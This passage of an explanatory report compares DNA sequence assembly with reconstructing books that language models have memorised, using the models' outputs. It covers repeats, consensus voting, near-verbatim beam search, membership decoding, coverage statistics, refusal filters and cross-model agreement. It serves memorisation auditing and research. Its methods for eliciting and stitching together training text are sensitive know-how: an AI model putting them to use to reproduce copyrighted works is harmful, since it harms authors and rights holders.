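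Whether there is one original to recover depends on the text. A novel has one, or at least a short list of editions. For a licence with small local changes, or an article built on a template, the model's most likely version could be a blend that nobody wrote. This would also fit the results of Ken Liu and colleagues, whose retrained model completed about 40% of the sequences they had deleted from the training data, often because near-duplicates remained.

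An auditor who has several editions should compare each contig with all of them and report whether any one edition contains the whole contig. If none does, but each part matches some edition, the contig may still be strong evidence that the model memorised the work, although it isn't a correct reconstruction of any published text.

### Which genomic remedies work on outputs

In genetics, the most reliable way to resolve repeats is to use longer reads, and this largely works for model outputs too. A single output that contains A-X-B shows what follows the first copy of X, which may be enough to determine the rest of the order. Many outputs are hundreds of words long, much longer than most refrains and quotations.

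A language model's output can contain a false join before assembly begins. A sequencing machine that reads through a repeat normally copies a single piece of DNA, so the letters on both sides come from the same place in the genome. A language model instead generates a continuation each time. If D usually follows a repeated passage X in the training data, a model that starts from A may write A-X-D, even if that sequence never appears there. Running the same prompt again could repeat the mistake.

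An auditor could check for this by prompting the model with the text before each copy of the repeat. If A leads through repeat X to B, and C leads through X to D, the model is probably using what came before the repeat. If both lead to D, the model may only be following the most common continuation, and the auditor shouldn't accept either join without other evidence. No one appears to have tried this test on an assembly, but it only requires extra prompts.

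Geneticists can also sequence both ends of a longer piece of DNA. They don't know the letters in between, but they know the order of the two reads and roughly how far apart they are, so the pair can span a repeat that neither read could span alone. Bresler and colleagues describe paired reads as an important extension of their method for machines that produce short reads.

A language model sometimes produces something similar when it writes part of B, drifts into invented text, and then returns to the source in D. This suggests that B comes before D, which is the information needed to resolve the A-X-B-Y-C-X-D-Y-E example. The distance between them is much less reliable, because the invented section can be any length and the model may have skipped several chapters. The order could also come from the prompt, as may have happened when inserted chapter headings brought Llama 3.1 70B back to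 *Harry Potter*. An auditor can use such pairs to support an order, but one pair is not enough to establish it.

Using depth to count copies does not work for model outputs, because the number of outputs that contain a passage mostly reflects how readily the model writes it. Without copy counts, an assembler cannot distinguish Gallé's seven-word "rose is a rose is a rose" from the shorter "rose is a rose", or from a version that repeats "is a rose" a hundred times.

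*On Strings Having the Same Length-k Substrings* (Bernardini, Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a fundamental difference that a counted list of k-mers fixes the exact length of the text, while an uncounted set gives only a minimum. Even A-X-B-X-C, which has one solution if the counts are known, could become A-X-B-X-B-X-C without them. The paper's algorithm can list as many of the shortest possible texts as the user asks for, but an auditor would have no reason to think that the shortest was right. Writers repeat themselves on purpose, and a chorus that occurs four times in the original would appear in the shortest text only as often as needed to include every k-mer.

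If none of these methods resolves a repeat, the assembler can stop at the repeat. It then reports A, B, C, D and E as separate contigs, perhaps with part of a repeat attached, without their order. Bresler and colleagues describe an inherent trade-off between longer contigs and fewer wrong joins. For books, this caution may leave only short contigs. Gallé and Tealdi had complete and exact counts of five-word runs, yet their passages averaged only 55 words. Longer outputs should allow longer contigs, but losing the counts makes long contigs harder to assemble.

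The auditor can keep some of the lost information by reporting the branch, for example as "A and X, followed by either B or D". This is less impressive than a finished page, but it is true, and later outputs might settle whether B or D follows.

### Why a wrong join can read well

A misassembly caused by a repeat is hard to notice because the text on both sides of the join is genuine. If the contig reads A-X-D, the book contains both A-X and X-D. Any stretch of the contig no longer than the outputs appears somewhere in the book, in the author's own grammar, vocabulary and style, so the join reads naturally even to someone who looks closely.

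The mistake is noticeable only in a longer stretch of text. If the assembler swaps two scenes of a novel, a character might answer a letter before it arrives. But swapping two verses in a song, two examples in an essay or two clauses in a contract may create no contradiction. "It was the worst of times, it was the best of times" is good English, and only someone who knows *A Tale of Two Cities* would notice the swap.

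A language model would probably judge joins poorly for the same reason. It could reject a join that doesn't make sense, but it would tend to accept a wrong one that sounds right, unless it had memorised the book and recalled the correct order.

Comparing reconstructions by how well they fit the outputs doesn't help either if the repeat meets Ukkonen's condition, because the correct text and the swapped one then fit equally well. Bresler and colleagues note, as a related limitation, that the read length their algorithm requires depends on the repeats in the genome, which researchers usually don't know in advance, and that the algorithm doesn't check whether its answer is correct.

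An auditor with a copy of the book held back for grading can check a reconstruction by finding each part of every contig in the book and counting the joins between passages that aren't adjacent. Without a copy, the auditor can only estimate the risk of such joins, for example by calculating the longest triple and interleaved repeats in known books of the same type. This calculation requires no model or outputs. If most comparable novels needed reads of 60 words, the auditor could have some confidence in an assembly from 200-word outputs, but not in one from 30-word fragments, even if it read well.

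## Can many imperfect outputs correct one another?

Besides repeats, an assembler has to handle wrong words in the outputs. DNA reads also contain errors, so geneticists read each part of the genome many times and take the most common result at each position. An auditor can likewise collect hundreds of outputs for one passage, but this may correct fewer errors, because a model tends to repeat the same mistake, whereas errors in DNA reads mostly fall in different places.

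### How assemblers remove errors

The simplest method is to discard rare k-mers. *Velvet* (2008), which introduced an assembler of the same name, includes simulations with 35-letter reads, 21-letter k-mers and an error rate of 1%. At a depth of 50, each true k-mer should appear without errors in about 17 reads, while a random error creates k-mers that mostly appear once. A program could delete every k-mer that appears fewer than three times and lose almost no true ones. According to the paper, however, this works only if the errors are random and the rare versions are not genuine variants.

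Velvet therefore starts with the shape of the graph. An error near the end of a read creates a dead end, or tip:

```
                       /- days
it was the best of ---<
                       \- times it was the worst of times
```

The program clips a tip only if it is shorter than twice k and another branch at the fork has more reads. The length limit protects genuine text that breaks off at a gap in coverage.

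An error in the middle of a read creates a bubble, where the path splits and soon rejoins, as it also does where two editions of a book differ. Velvet explores the graph outwards from a starting point and treats links with many reads as shorter. When two paths reach the same node, the program aligns them and, if they are similar enough, merges them into the path that reached it first. This is usually the path with more reads, so merging amounts to a majority vote. The program deletes the remaining low-depth parts of the graph only after these steps.

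Merging bubbles can also destroy genuine text. In a test on human DNA, Velvet merged some repeats that were similar but not identical. The same could happen in the de Bruijn graph of the Dickens passage, where "was the best of times" and "was the worst of times" start and end at the same nodes and differ by one word. A program that treated them as a bubble would delete either "best" or "worst".

Overlap assemblers can correct errors by taking a majority vote directly across the reads. If 8 out of 50 reads have the wrong letter at some position, the correct letter in the other 42 is used. Recanati, Brüls and d'Aspremont (2016), in *A spectral algorithm for fast de novo layout*, put long reads in order, divided the layout into overlapping windows of about 3,000 letters, and derived one consensus sequence for each window. Reads of this type had an error rate of around 15%, but the assembled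 bacterial genomes were about 99% identical to the reference. The method needs enough reads and reasonably random errors.

### When more votes make the answer worse

Suppose that each read has an independent 10% chance of having the wrong word at a given position. In the worst case, all the wrong reads have the same wrong word. A vote of five reads then fails if three or more are wrong:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086

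The vote is wrong less than 1% of the time. Now suppose that a language model gives the wrong word a probability of 60% and the right one 40%:

| Number of votes | Vote is wrong if the wrong word has a 10% chance | Vote is wrong if the wrong word has a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 60% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 68% |
| 25 | 0.00002% | 85% |
| 101 | practically never | 98% |

The model's samples can be as independent of each other as sequencing reads, but they all come from the same probability distribution, which here gives the wrong word the highest probability. A vote picks the most common answer, so adding more samples makes it more likely to pick the wrong word.

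Voting helps if the model gives the right word the highest probability. If the right word has a 60% probability and one wrong word has the other 40%, a majority vote over 101 samples would be right about 98% of the time, compared with 60% for a single sample. But greedy decoding would get the same answer from one output.

A model can assign a higher probability to a slightly wrong version of a passage than to the exact text. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper and colleagues gave the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 1 a 50-token prompt from *The Great Gatsby* and calculated the probabilities of several continuations. The greedy continuation, which was slightly wrong, had a probability of 14.77%, compared with 14.31% for the exact text and 6.71% for another near-copy.

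If an auditor collected 100 outputs and counted identical passages, either the greedy version or the exact text could easily come out ahead. With about 37,000 outputs, the greedy version would beat the exact text 95% of the time, so collecting more outputs would make the auditor more likely to pick the wrong text.

Voting on each word separately can produce a different answer from voting on whole passages. In this invented example, the source has "the green light":

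| Output | Share of outputs in case A | Share of outputs in case B |
|---|---|---|
| the green light | 40% | 0% |
| a green lamp | 30% | 0% |
| a pale light | 30% | 0% |
| a green light | 0% | 34% |
| the pale light | 0% | 33% |
| the green lamp | 0% | 33% |

In case A, a vote on whole passages gives the right answer, but a word-by-word vote gives "a green light", which appears in none of the outputs. In case B, consensus works as intended. Every output contains an error, but the errors are in different places, so the word-by-word vote recovers "the green light". Without a copy of the source, an auditor can't tell which case applies, but can check whether any single output contains the text that won the vote.

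### When one wrong word changes the rest

A wrong word in a model's output can change everything after it, unlike a misread letter of DNA. If each word carries a 2% risk that the output permanently departs from the source, then of 100 outputs that start correctly, about 36 still follow the source after 50 words, 13 after 100 and 2 after 200. The other 98 will mostly differ from each other, so the two that match might still stand out, unless the program discards rare text.

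Velvet's rule for tips doesn't work well on outputs like these. With seven-word k-mers, the program would clip only tips shorter than 14 words, so an invented ending of 100 words would survive. *Velvet* describes an accumulation of errors this long as hard to distinguish from new sequence. The rule can also remove the true text. If 60 outputs continue with the wrong word at a fork and 40 with the right one, but those 40 stop a few words later, the program would clip the correct branch because it is short and has fewer reads.

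Discarding rare k-mers has a similar drawback. If a memorised passage has a 1% chance of appearing in any one output, then in 100 outputs it has a 37% chance of appearing exactly once and a 26% chance of appearing more often. A filter that removed everything seen only once would delete the passage more often than it kept it, while a stock phrase that the model writes constantly would survive. The filter would still remove a lot of invented text, which tends to vary between outputs. An auditor should save the text that the filter removes, especially long runs, and not treat its rarity as proof that the model invented it.

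### Systematic errors in DNA sequencing

Voting can't remove some errors in DNA sequencing either. Nanopore machines pass DNA through a tiny pore and measure an electrical signal. The signal changes little within a run of identical letters, so the machine can miscount them. In tests reported in *Accurately assembling nanopore sequencing data of highly pathogenic bacteria* (2025), such runs caused 25% of the errors.

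More reads don't help if most of them contain the same error. Huang, Liu and Shih (2021), in *Homopolish*, explain that a popular correction program leaves many systematic errors because only a minority of reads are correct at those positions. In *Portable Rabies Virus Sequencing in Canine Rabies Endemic Countries* (2020), accuracy improved little above a depth of 50, probably for this reason. *A comparison of short- and long-read whole-genome sequencing for microbial pathogen epidemiology* (2025) found that accuracy similarly levelled off above a depth of 80 with newer software.

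These errors are now rare, though. *How low can you go?* (2024) reports that bacterial genomes assembled only from nanopore reads often have fewer than ten errors left, usually in long runs of one letter or where the DNA is chemically modified. Geneticists therefore know where to look, but a language model's most likely word can be wrong wherever an author made an unusual choice, which in a novel could be in any sentence.

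To fix systematic errors, geneticists need evidence that doesn't share them. Homopolish, the program by Huang and colleagues, compares a draft genome with those of related organisms. In one bacterial genome, it reduced missing letters from 2,417 to 128 and extra letters from 538 to 24. It was less effective for rare species, which have fewer known relatives.

The opposite strand of the DNA is another source of evidence. The two strands carry the same information in complementary letters, and the machine reads them in opposite directions. *Highly multiplexed, fast and accurate nanopore sequencing* (2019) proposes that a sequence causing an error on one strand may therefore not cause it on the other.

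### Counting near-verbatim versions together

An auditor measuring memorisation doesn't always need to know which version is exact. In the *Gatsby* example, the three continuations have a combined probability of 35.8%. All the versions that Cooper and colleagues found within five token edits of the source have a combined probability of at least 71.6%, five times that of the exact text.

The differences are often trivial. A common one is spacing around punctuation, such as an extra space after the dash in "money—that". If the auditor normalises punctuation and spacing first, these versions become identical and their votes count together. Other differences involve spelling or small changes in grammar, and some may come from different editions.

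Near-verbatim versions matter more for larger models. For Llama 2 70B, 1,606 of the 13,390 overlapping *Gatsby* passages reached the usual 0.1% threshold only when the researchers included these versions. For 1,289 of those passages, the exact wording had zero probability when the model sampled from its 40 most probable tokens, so an auditor using the same prompts and sampling rule would never get the exact text, however many outputs they collected.

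Adding up the probabilities of all the versions directly is impractical. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion texts differ from a 50-token target by at most two substitutions. Sampling also takes many outputs. If the combined probability is 0.1%, an auditor needs about 3,000 outputs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one near-copy, and about 100,000 to estimate the probability with a standard error of 10% of its value.

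Cooper and colleagues therefore adapted beam search, the method that earlier reproduced *Harry Potter*. Their program keeps 20 candidate continuations. At each step, it extends every candidate with each of its 40 most probable next tokens, which gives up to 800 new candidates, and keeps the best 20. At the final step, it keeps them all, compares them with the target, and adds up the probabilities of those within the permitted number of edits.

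The total is a guaranteed minimum, because each probability is exact and the program can only miss versions, never invent them. Running the search costs about as much as generating 20 outputs:

| Method | Tokens the model processes for one passage |
|---|---|
| Exact wording only | 100 |
| Constrained beam search | 1,030 |
| 3,000 samples | 147,050 |
| 100,000 samples | 4,900,050 |

The program can't drop a version whose probability stays above 1/21, or about 4.8%, at every step. To drop it, the program would need 20 others at least as probable, and the 21 probabilities would then add up to more than 100%. Less probable versions could be dropped, but they are usually kept because they rarely depart from the most probable next token. A 50-token continuation with a probability of at least 0.1% can depart from it at most nine times.

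In a test on one *Gatsby* passage with Llama 2 7B, the search accounted for about 89% of the probability that the researchers estimated from large samples. Among 10,000 Wikipedia passages, the exact calculation found 161 that OLMo 2 32B would reproduce word for word with a probability of at least 0.1%, and the search missed 19 of them completely. But when up to five edits were allowed, the search found 257 passages. It found almost none in matched controls from after the model's training cutoff, so the extra matches were probably not coincidences.

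The method measures memorisation but doesn't correct the text. It requires the model's token probabilities and a copy of the source, and a high total doesn't show which version the author wrote. An auditor assembling outputs could still use the idea of grouping them, counting near-identical outputs as support for one passage while keeping their different wordings as branches. This would avoid splitting the evidence among variants or assuming that the most common one is the original.

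### Varying the prompt

The word a model gives the highest probability depends on the preceding text, so changing the prompt may change that word. Varying the prompt could therefore serve the same purpose as reading the opposite strand of DNA. Cooper and colleagues did something related when they mapped memorisation across whole books with overlapping windows. Each position fell inside about ten targets, each with a different prompt, and the map shows the highest probability among them.

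Taking the highest value works because the researchers already knew the right text. An auditor without a copy would have to take a vote among the outputs, preferably with one vote per prompt so that 1,000 outputs from one prompt don't outweigh the rest. If each prompt had an independent 30% chance of making the model prefer the same wrong word, a majority vote of five prompts would choose that word about 16% of the time.

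That assumption is optimistic, because a model that generally prefers American spelling will probably write "Mom" after any prompt. The prompts would also have to lead to the same passage, and an auditor without a copy of the text would have to take them from earlier outputs, which may contain errors. No published study appears to have tested whether voting across prompts recovers memorised text more accurately than voting on outputs from one prompt.

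### Using a second model as a guide

Another approach compares the audited model with one that probably hasn't memorised the text. If both models give a word a high probability, the word may simply be common. If only the audited model does, it may have learned the word from that passage. Chen and Shokri (2026), in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, use this comparison to choose each token during generation. They call the method membership decoding because it favours tokens that appear to belong to the training data.

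At each step, the program takes the 20 tokens that the audited model considers most probable and gives each a score:

score = 2 × p ÷ (1.5 × r + 0.5)

Here p is the token's probability in the audited model and r is its probability in the second one, the reference model. The program picks the token with the highest score, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This can reverse the 60–40 preference from earlier:

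| Token | Audited model | Reference model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong but common | 60% | 50% | 0.96 |
| Right but unusual | 40% | 5% | 1.39 |

If the reference model gave both tokens 5%, the wrong one would score 2.09 and win. The method can therefore correct a preference for ordinary language, but not a preference that only the audited model has. The 0.5 in the formula stops very rare tokens from winning just because the reference model gives them almost no probability. A plain ratio of the two probabilities repaired no endings when Chen and Shokri tried it on the Pythia models.

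They tested the method on five Pythia models with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters, using a 70-million-parameter version as the reference. The test passages came from seven collections of training text, including Wikipedia, scientific papers and computer code. The model received the start of each passage and had to produce the last ten tokens exactly. Chen and Shokri grouped the endings by how many of the ten tokens were not the model's first choice, given the correct text before them:

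| Tokens that were not the first choice | Greedy decoding | Membership decoding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% correct | 84–88% correct |
| One | 0% | 5–9% |
| Two | 0% | under 1% |

The method recovered some text that greedy decoding can't produce, but it also introduced errors into 12–16% of the endings that greedy decoding got right. The program can't detect where the model is wrong, so it has to choose at every step, and one bad choice makes the ending wrong.

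For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, about 10.5% of all endings needed no correction and 8.2% needed one. Switching completely to membership decoding would spoil about 1.4% of all endings and repair only about 0.8%, according to a rough estimate from the average success rates. An auditor would do better to keep the results of both methods, although choosing between them would again be difficult without a copy of the source.

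In a separate test on single tokens that greedy decoding got wrong, the right token was among the model's top 20 in 72–82% of cases, depending on the collection, but membership decoding picked it in only 3–8%. Longer endings were about as hard to repair. Among endings that needed one correction, the 2.8-billion-parameter model reproduced 6.6% of those with ten tokens and 6.0% of those with 50.

Membership decoding also needs access that many auditors lack. The service must return the probabilities of the top 20 tokens, and the reference model must use the same tokenizer as the service's model. Chen and Shokri suggest that an outsider could train a reference model for a commercial system from public data and the developer's published tokenizer, but they tested only open models. The comparison will be much less informative if the reference model has also memorised the passage, because both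 models will then give the right word a high probability.

An assembler could use the same comparison where its graph forks. It would calculate the probability of each branch in both models and mark the branch that the audited model favours more than the reference does. Nobody appears to have tried this. Membership decoding often chose the wrong token, so an auditor should use the result to decide which branch to investigate first, not to delete the other.

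## How do model outputs differ from reads of a single genome?

Majority voting can fail even if the outputs are independent, because they all come from the same model. Geneticists decide how many reads an assembly needs using formulas that assume the reads are independent and come from random positions in the genome. Model outputs can be independent in a limited sense, but they don't start at random positions in a book.

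### What independence means here

Suppose that an auditor sends one prompt to one model many times, always with the same sampling rule and in a new conversation. Each output is then an independent draw from the same probability distribution:

P(output 1, output 2, … | prompt) = P(output 1 | prompt) × P(output 2 | prompt) × …

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues tested one consequence of this in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024). If a passage has probability p of appearing in one output, it should appear at least once in n outputs with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. They generated 1,000 outputs for each of 250 Wikipedia passages with a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, and the results matched the formula. A larger Pythia model had a 16.2% probability of producing another of their examples, so 14 attempts would have a more than 90% chance of producing it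 at least once.

This independence holds only for a fixed prompt. When an auditor uses several prompts, the outputs cluster by prompt. Suppose that half of the prompts make the model produce a passage 85% of the time, and the other half only 15% of the time. The passage appears in half of the outputs overall, but if one output contains it, the next output from the same prompt has about a 75% chance of containing it too, because the prompt is probably one of the effective ones.

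Independence also doesn't determine where in the source the outputs start. If a prompt always leads a model to the opening of chapter 1, an auditor could collect a million independent outputs without seeing chapter 2.

### What random positions would achieve

Eric Lander and Michael Waterman published the standard theory of random sequencing in 1988. According to *Extension of Lander-Waterman theory for sequencing filtered DNA libraries* (Wendl and Barbazuk, 2005), the theory assumes an infinitely long genome, a collection of fragments that represents the whole genome without bias, and independent reads that all follow the same distribution. It also ignores repeats and errors.

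Take a book of 100,000 tokens, 1,000 outputs of 500 tokens each, and a minimum overlap of 50 tokens. If every output were an exact copy from a random position, the depth would be:

depth = 1,000 × 500 ÷ 100,000 = 5

Any one output has a 0.5% chance of covering a given token. The chance that all 1,000 miss it is 0.995 to the power of 1,000, which is very close to e^(−5), where e is about 2.718:

share missed = e^(−depth) = e^(−5) = 0.7%

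To find the number of contigs, count their final outputs, since each contig has exactly one. An output is the last in its contig if no other output starts within the next 450 tokens, because one that started later would overlap it by fewer than 50. On average, 4.5 outputs start in a stretch of that length, so the chance that none does is e^(−4.5), or 1.1%:

contigs = 1,000 × e^(−4.5) = 11

The auditor would have almost the whole book in about 11 pieces, averaging around 9,000 tokens each. With 2,000 outputs, the pieces would usually join into one.

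### When outputs favour part of the book

Now suppose that 80% of the outputs come from the same 10% of the book. The average depth is still 5, but the result is much worse:

| Part of the book | Outputs | Depth | Share missed | Contigs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The favoured 10% | 800 | 40 | Practically none | 1 |
| The other 90% | 200 | 1.1 | 33% | 74 |
| Whole book | 1,000 | 5 | 30% | 75 |

The contigs in the neglected part would average about 820 tokens, not much longer than a single output. The auditor would need about 4,400 outputs to reduce the missing share of the whole book to 0.7%, and most of the extra ones would repeat text already recovered.

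The figures in this table come from treating the two parts as separate sources and adding up the results. *PHACCS, an online tool* does the same for communities of viruses, calculating the expected number of contigs for each genetic type from the number of fragments that type should contribute. Its formulas also give the number of fragments that join no others. By these formulas, about 27 of the 74 contigs in the neglected 90% of the book would be single outputs.

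The 80% and 10% figures are invented, but model outputs are clearly uneven. For example, the extraction probabilities for *Harry Potter* differ greatly between passages, even in a model that has memorised nearly all of the book.

Invented text lowers the depth further, and the number of contigs depends on where it occurs in the outputs. If 60% of the 1,000 outputs were entirely invented and the other 400 were exact, the depth would be 2. It would also be 2 if every output followed the book for 200 tokens and then invented the rest. In both cases the auditor would miss 13.5% of the book, but the 400 exact outputs would form about 66 contigs and the 1,000 partly exact ones about 223. An auditor should therefore report both the depth and how long the outputs follow a source.

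### Passages that no output reaches

More sampling fills some gaps but not others. Wendl and Barbazuk call a stretch of DNA a "sequence gap" if the laboratory's prepared fragments include it but no read covers it. More reads will eventually close such a gap. A "library gap" is a stretch missing from the prepared fragments, so no amount of sequencing can close it. They studied maize, where laboratories filter out the repetitive DNA that makes up as much as 80% of the genome and keep the stretches between repeats.

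A passage that none of the auditor's prompts ever elicits from a model is like a library gap. If such passages make up 20% of the book, 1,000 outputs spread evenly over the rest would miss 20.2% of the book, and 10,000 would still miss 20.0%. Wendl and Barbazuk point out that *de novo* assembly can't strictly distinguish the two kinds of gap without other information about how the pieces connect. Unlike a sequencing laboratory, though, an auditor can try new prompts, which may elicit passages that the earlier ones could not.

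More sequence is missed near the edges of the islands, because each read from the filtered maize DNA has to fit inside an island and few reads reach the ends. For islands of 3,000 letters, Wendl and Barbazuk calculate that about 4% of the sequence would still be missing at a depth of 8, whereas an unfiltered genome would have the same share missing at a depth just above 3.

A memorised passage surrounded by text the model hasn't memorised would probably have this problem mainly at its beginning. An output that starts inside the passage can run past the end into invented text, but it can't go back to cover the opening. At a depth of 5 with 500-token outputs, one output starts every 100 tokens on average, so the first would typically start about 100 tokens into the passage, missing 10% of a 1,000-token passage. An auditor who knew the words just before the passage might recover the opening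 by quoting them in a prompt.

### What 30,000 outputs are worth

Clustering by prompt makes a large sample less informative than it looks. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people from each household, and correct for it with a number called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (outputs per prompt − 1) × within-prompt correlation

effective sample size = number of outputs ÷ design effect

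The correlation is 0 if two outputs from the same prompt are no more alike than two from different prompts, and 1 if every output from a prompt gives the same result. For the prompts that succeed 85% or 15% of the time, it is about 0.5. With 300 prompts and 100 outputs from each, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5, so the 30,000 outputs carry about as much information as 600 independent ones:

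| Prompts | Outputs per prompt | Total outputs | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100 | 30,000 | 594 |
| 300 | 1,000 | 300,000 | 599 |
| 3,000 | 10 | 30,000 | 5,455 |
| 30,000 | 1 | 30,000 | 30,000 |

Collecting ten times as many outputs from the same prompts makes the estimate almost no more precise, but spreading the same number of outputs over more prompts makes it much more precise. If half of the 30,000 outputs contained the passage, an auditor who ignored the clustering of outputs by prompt would report a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, when the correct figure is about 2.

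The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and the real value would vary between passages and models. The formula applies only to averages over a wider set of possible prompts. If an auditor wants the success rate for just these 300 prompts, clustering doesn't make the estimate less precise. Repeated sampling can still help assembly, because 100 outputs from one prompt can reveal a passage that a single output would miss.

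### Prompts built from earlier outputs

When a model continues a book from its own earlier outputs, the outputs in each chain depend on one another, so 20 chains of 50 outputs may be closer to 20 independent observations than to 1,000.

The overlaps can also be artificial. Suppose a program puts the last 50 tokens of each output into the next prompt, then saves the prompt and the new output together as one read. Every pair of neighbouring reads will have a perfect 50-token overlap, even if the model invented all the text. The auditor should save only the newly generated text as a read and keep a separate record of which output each prompt came from.

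Choosing prompts based on earlier results creates another bias. If an auditor finds a promising scene and asks ten more questions about it, depth rises where the model already produces text readily and stays low everywhere else. This is a sensible way to extend a contig, but those outputs would bias an estimate of how much of the book the model emits.

### Filters and refusals

Commercial services can also remove outputs before the auditor sees them. Xinyue Liu and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro often returned an empty response marked "RECITATION", along with the book's title and the start and end of the match.

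A filter like this can leave the remaining outputs independent, but it removes the ones most useful for assembly. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 outputs contain a long exact passage and the filter blocks 45 of them. The auditor sees long passages in 5 of 955 outputs, about 0.5%, although the model produced them 5% of the time. More sampling from the same service won't correct this bias. The auditor should count blocked responses separately from ordinary failures, because a block message that names a book is some evidence of a match, even though it provides no text to assemble.

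### Passages the prompt did not ask for

An auditor can't rely on prompts alone to put outputs in order, because a model may output text from a part of the book that the prompt didn't describe. As noted earlier, this was true of 39.9% of GPT-4o's runs of more than 20 words. Liu and colleagues found lower shares for Gemini 2.5 Pro (21.1%) and DeepSeek-V3.1 (14.3%). These are shares of distinct runs, not of all outputs, and a run counts if any prompt for a different passage produced it, even if the prompt for its own passage did too.

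The prompts still influenced which passages appeared. When a model produced text from a different passage, that passage was among the 10% most similar to the prompt in 42.5% of cases, compared with 9.7% for passages chosen at random. Of 13,263 distinct pairs of prompt and passage, 5,007 were more than 50 passages apart in the book, or at least 15,000 words.

This can fill assembly gaps that no prompt targeted, but it can also create false joins within a single output. When given a summary of one passage in Kazuo Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day*, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote its own version, switched to more than 100 words copied from a passage eight places later, and then returned to the subject of the summary. An auditor who treated the whole output as one read would join text that isn't adjacent in the novel.

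In GPT-4o's outputs for Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children*, 23 different prompts led to the same passage, and one of the outputs contains much of it twice. In an assembly, the passage would have many different texts before it, as it would if Rushdie had repeated it throughout the novel. The auditor could easily mistake the model's tendency to produce the passage repeatedly for a repeat in the source.

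### Why a second model is not an independent check

A laboratory can check one sequencing machine against another that makes different errors. An auditor comparing models from two companies may not get as independent a check, because Liu and colleagues found that their three models reproduced largely the same words.

They measured agreement between two models by dividing the number of words in a book that both models' outputs covered by the number that either model's outputs covered. They also compared each model with itself by splitting its 100 outputs per passage into two halves. The halves scored 0.650 to 0.689, and pairs of different models scored 90–97% as high. Switching to another company's model therefore changed the covered words only slightly more than drawing new outputs from the same model did.

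Two models that each cover 48.5% of a book, the average, would together cover about 73% of it if they were independent. With an agreement score of about 0.63, they would together cover only about 60%.

Liu and colleagues attribute the agreement mainly to shared training data. Some of it may also come from ordinary phrases and prompt leakage, because all three models had the same further training and the same prompts. Whatever the reason, the auditor shouldn't count the same join from two models as two independent observations. Both models may have learned it from the same faulty copy, just as samples from one model can share an error.

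### Many sources in one sample

Some kinds of genetic data resemble model outputs more closely than reads from a single genome do. A metagenome is the combined DNA of a whole community of organisms, such as the microbes in soil. Some species are common and others rare, so their depths differ. Wendl, Kota and colleagues (2012), in *Coverage theories for metagenomic DNA sequencing*, cite a community of about 1,200 kinds of virus in which the ten most common made up 22% of the total mass. The usual formula for the depth of one species is:

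depth = share of reads from the species × number of reads × read length ÷ genome size

If an auditor sampled a model without naming any book, and 0.1% of the outputs came from a particular 100,000-token novel, sampling the novel to a depth of 5 would take a million 500-token outputs. With only 1,000 outputs, the auditor would have a 37% chance of getting nothing from the novel.

Wendl and colleagues argue that such averages are inadequate for planning, because two species with the same depth can have very different chances of a complete assembly. The same is true of texts. At a depth of 5, a 10,000-token short story and the novel would both lack 0.7% of their text, but the story would form about one contig and the novel about 11. Wendl and colleagues instead calculate the probability that a chosen species has no gaps. Their results agreed reasonably well with data from a community of 12 bacteria,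 and they attribute the differences to uneven coverage.

That theory allows for species that differ in abundance, but it normally assumes that reads are equally likely to come from any position within one genome. A model can emit one chapter of a book readily and the next hardly ever. The auditor also changes the mixture of outputs by asking about a particular book, whereas a geneticist's question doesn't change how abundant a microbe is. Finally, every genuine read in a metagenome comes from some organism, but a model can invent text that has no source.

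These differences rule out some of the methods. *Sequencing genomes from mixed DNA samples* reports that two assemblers that use depth to tell species apart perform poorly when coverage is uneven. An auditor who sorted passages into books by depth would make similar mistakes. *Metagenomic Data Assembly* describes how another program, metaSPAdes, hides the rare variants of a species to produce one consensus sequence. A consensus is useful for identifying a microbe, but in an audit it could remove the wording of a less common edition, or the author's exact words if the model usually gets them wrong.

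Geneticists can also divide a microbial community into simpler samples. *MetaSort untangles metagenome assembly by reducing microbial community complexity* did this with saliva. Half of the assembled sequence from the simpler samples was in pieces of at least 6,877 letters, compared with 250 for the original sample, although the two assemblies used different software. But the laboratory had to copy the DNA in the simpler samples many times before sequencing. This made the depth very uneven, and the reads covered between 3.5% and 88.2% of each genome. Asking a model about one book at a time may similarly reduce the number of sources to confuse but make the coverage of each more uneven.

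### One source, unevenly copied

A single cell contains too little DNA to sequence directly, so a laboratory must first copy it many times. *SPAdes* (Bankevich, Nurk and colleagues, 2012) reports that this causes highly uneven coverage, more errors, and chimeric reads, which join pieces from different parts of the genome. All three resemble problems with model outputs from a single book, and the passage from *The Remains of the Day* is much like a chimeric read.

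Under the Lander–Waterman formulas, a depth of about 15 should be enough for a complete assembly of the bacterium *E. coli*, but one single-cell dataset still had gaps at an average depth of 600.

SPAdes, developed by Bankevich and colleagues, raises its depth limit gradually instead of applying one fixed limit to the whole graph. It also checks the length and shape of each path, so it is less likely to delete genuine sequence just because it is rare. Like some other assemblers, it builds graphs with several values of k. These features make it a better starting point for model outputs than an assembler designed for even depth.

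Gaps in model outputs are harder to fill than gaps in reads of a single cell's genome. The copying process favours different parts of the genome in different cells, so a second cell can supply what the first one lacked. Running the same model again favours the same text, and even another company's model tends to cover the same words. Chimeric reads also join mostly random places, so the same false join rarely occurs many times, whereas a model may make the same wrong transition whenever it receives a similar prompt.

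### Text that appears only under some conditions

A cell copies its active genes into RNA, and together these copies are called the transcriptome. A very active gene may have thousands of copies, while an inactive one may have none. The number of copies of each gene changes with conditions, much as a model's outputs change with the prompt. A geneticist who finds no RNA from a gene can't conclude that the gene is missing, just as a failed extraction doesn't rule out that the model memorised the text.

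Transcriptome assemblers are also more suitable because they produce many separate sequences and don't place the genes in order along a chromosome. When a model has memorised a book only in patches, recovering a set of separate passages is a more realistic goal than recovering one continuous text.

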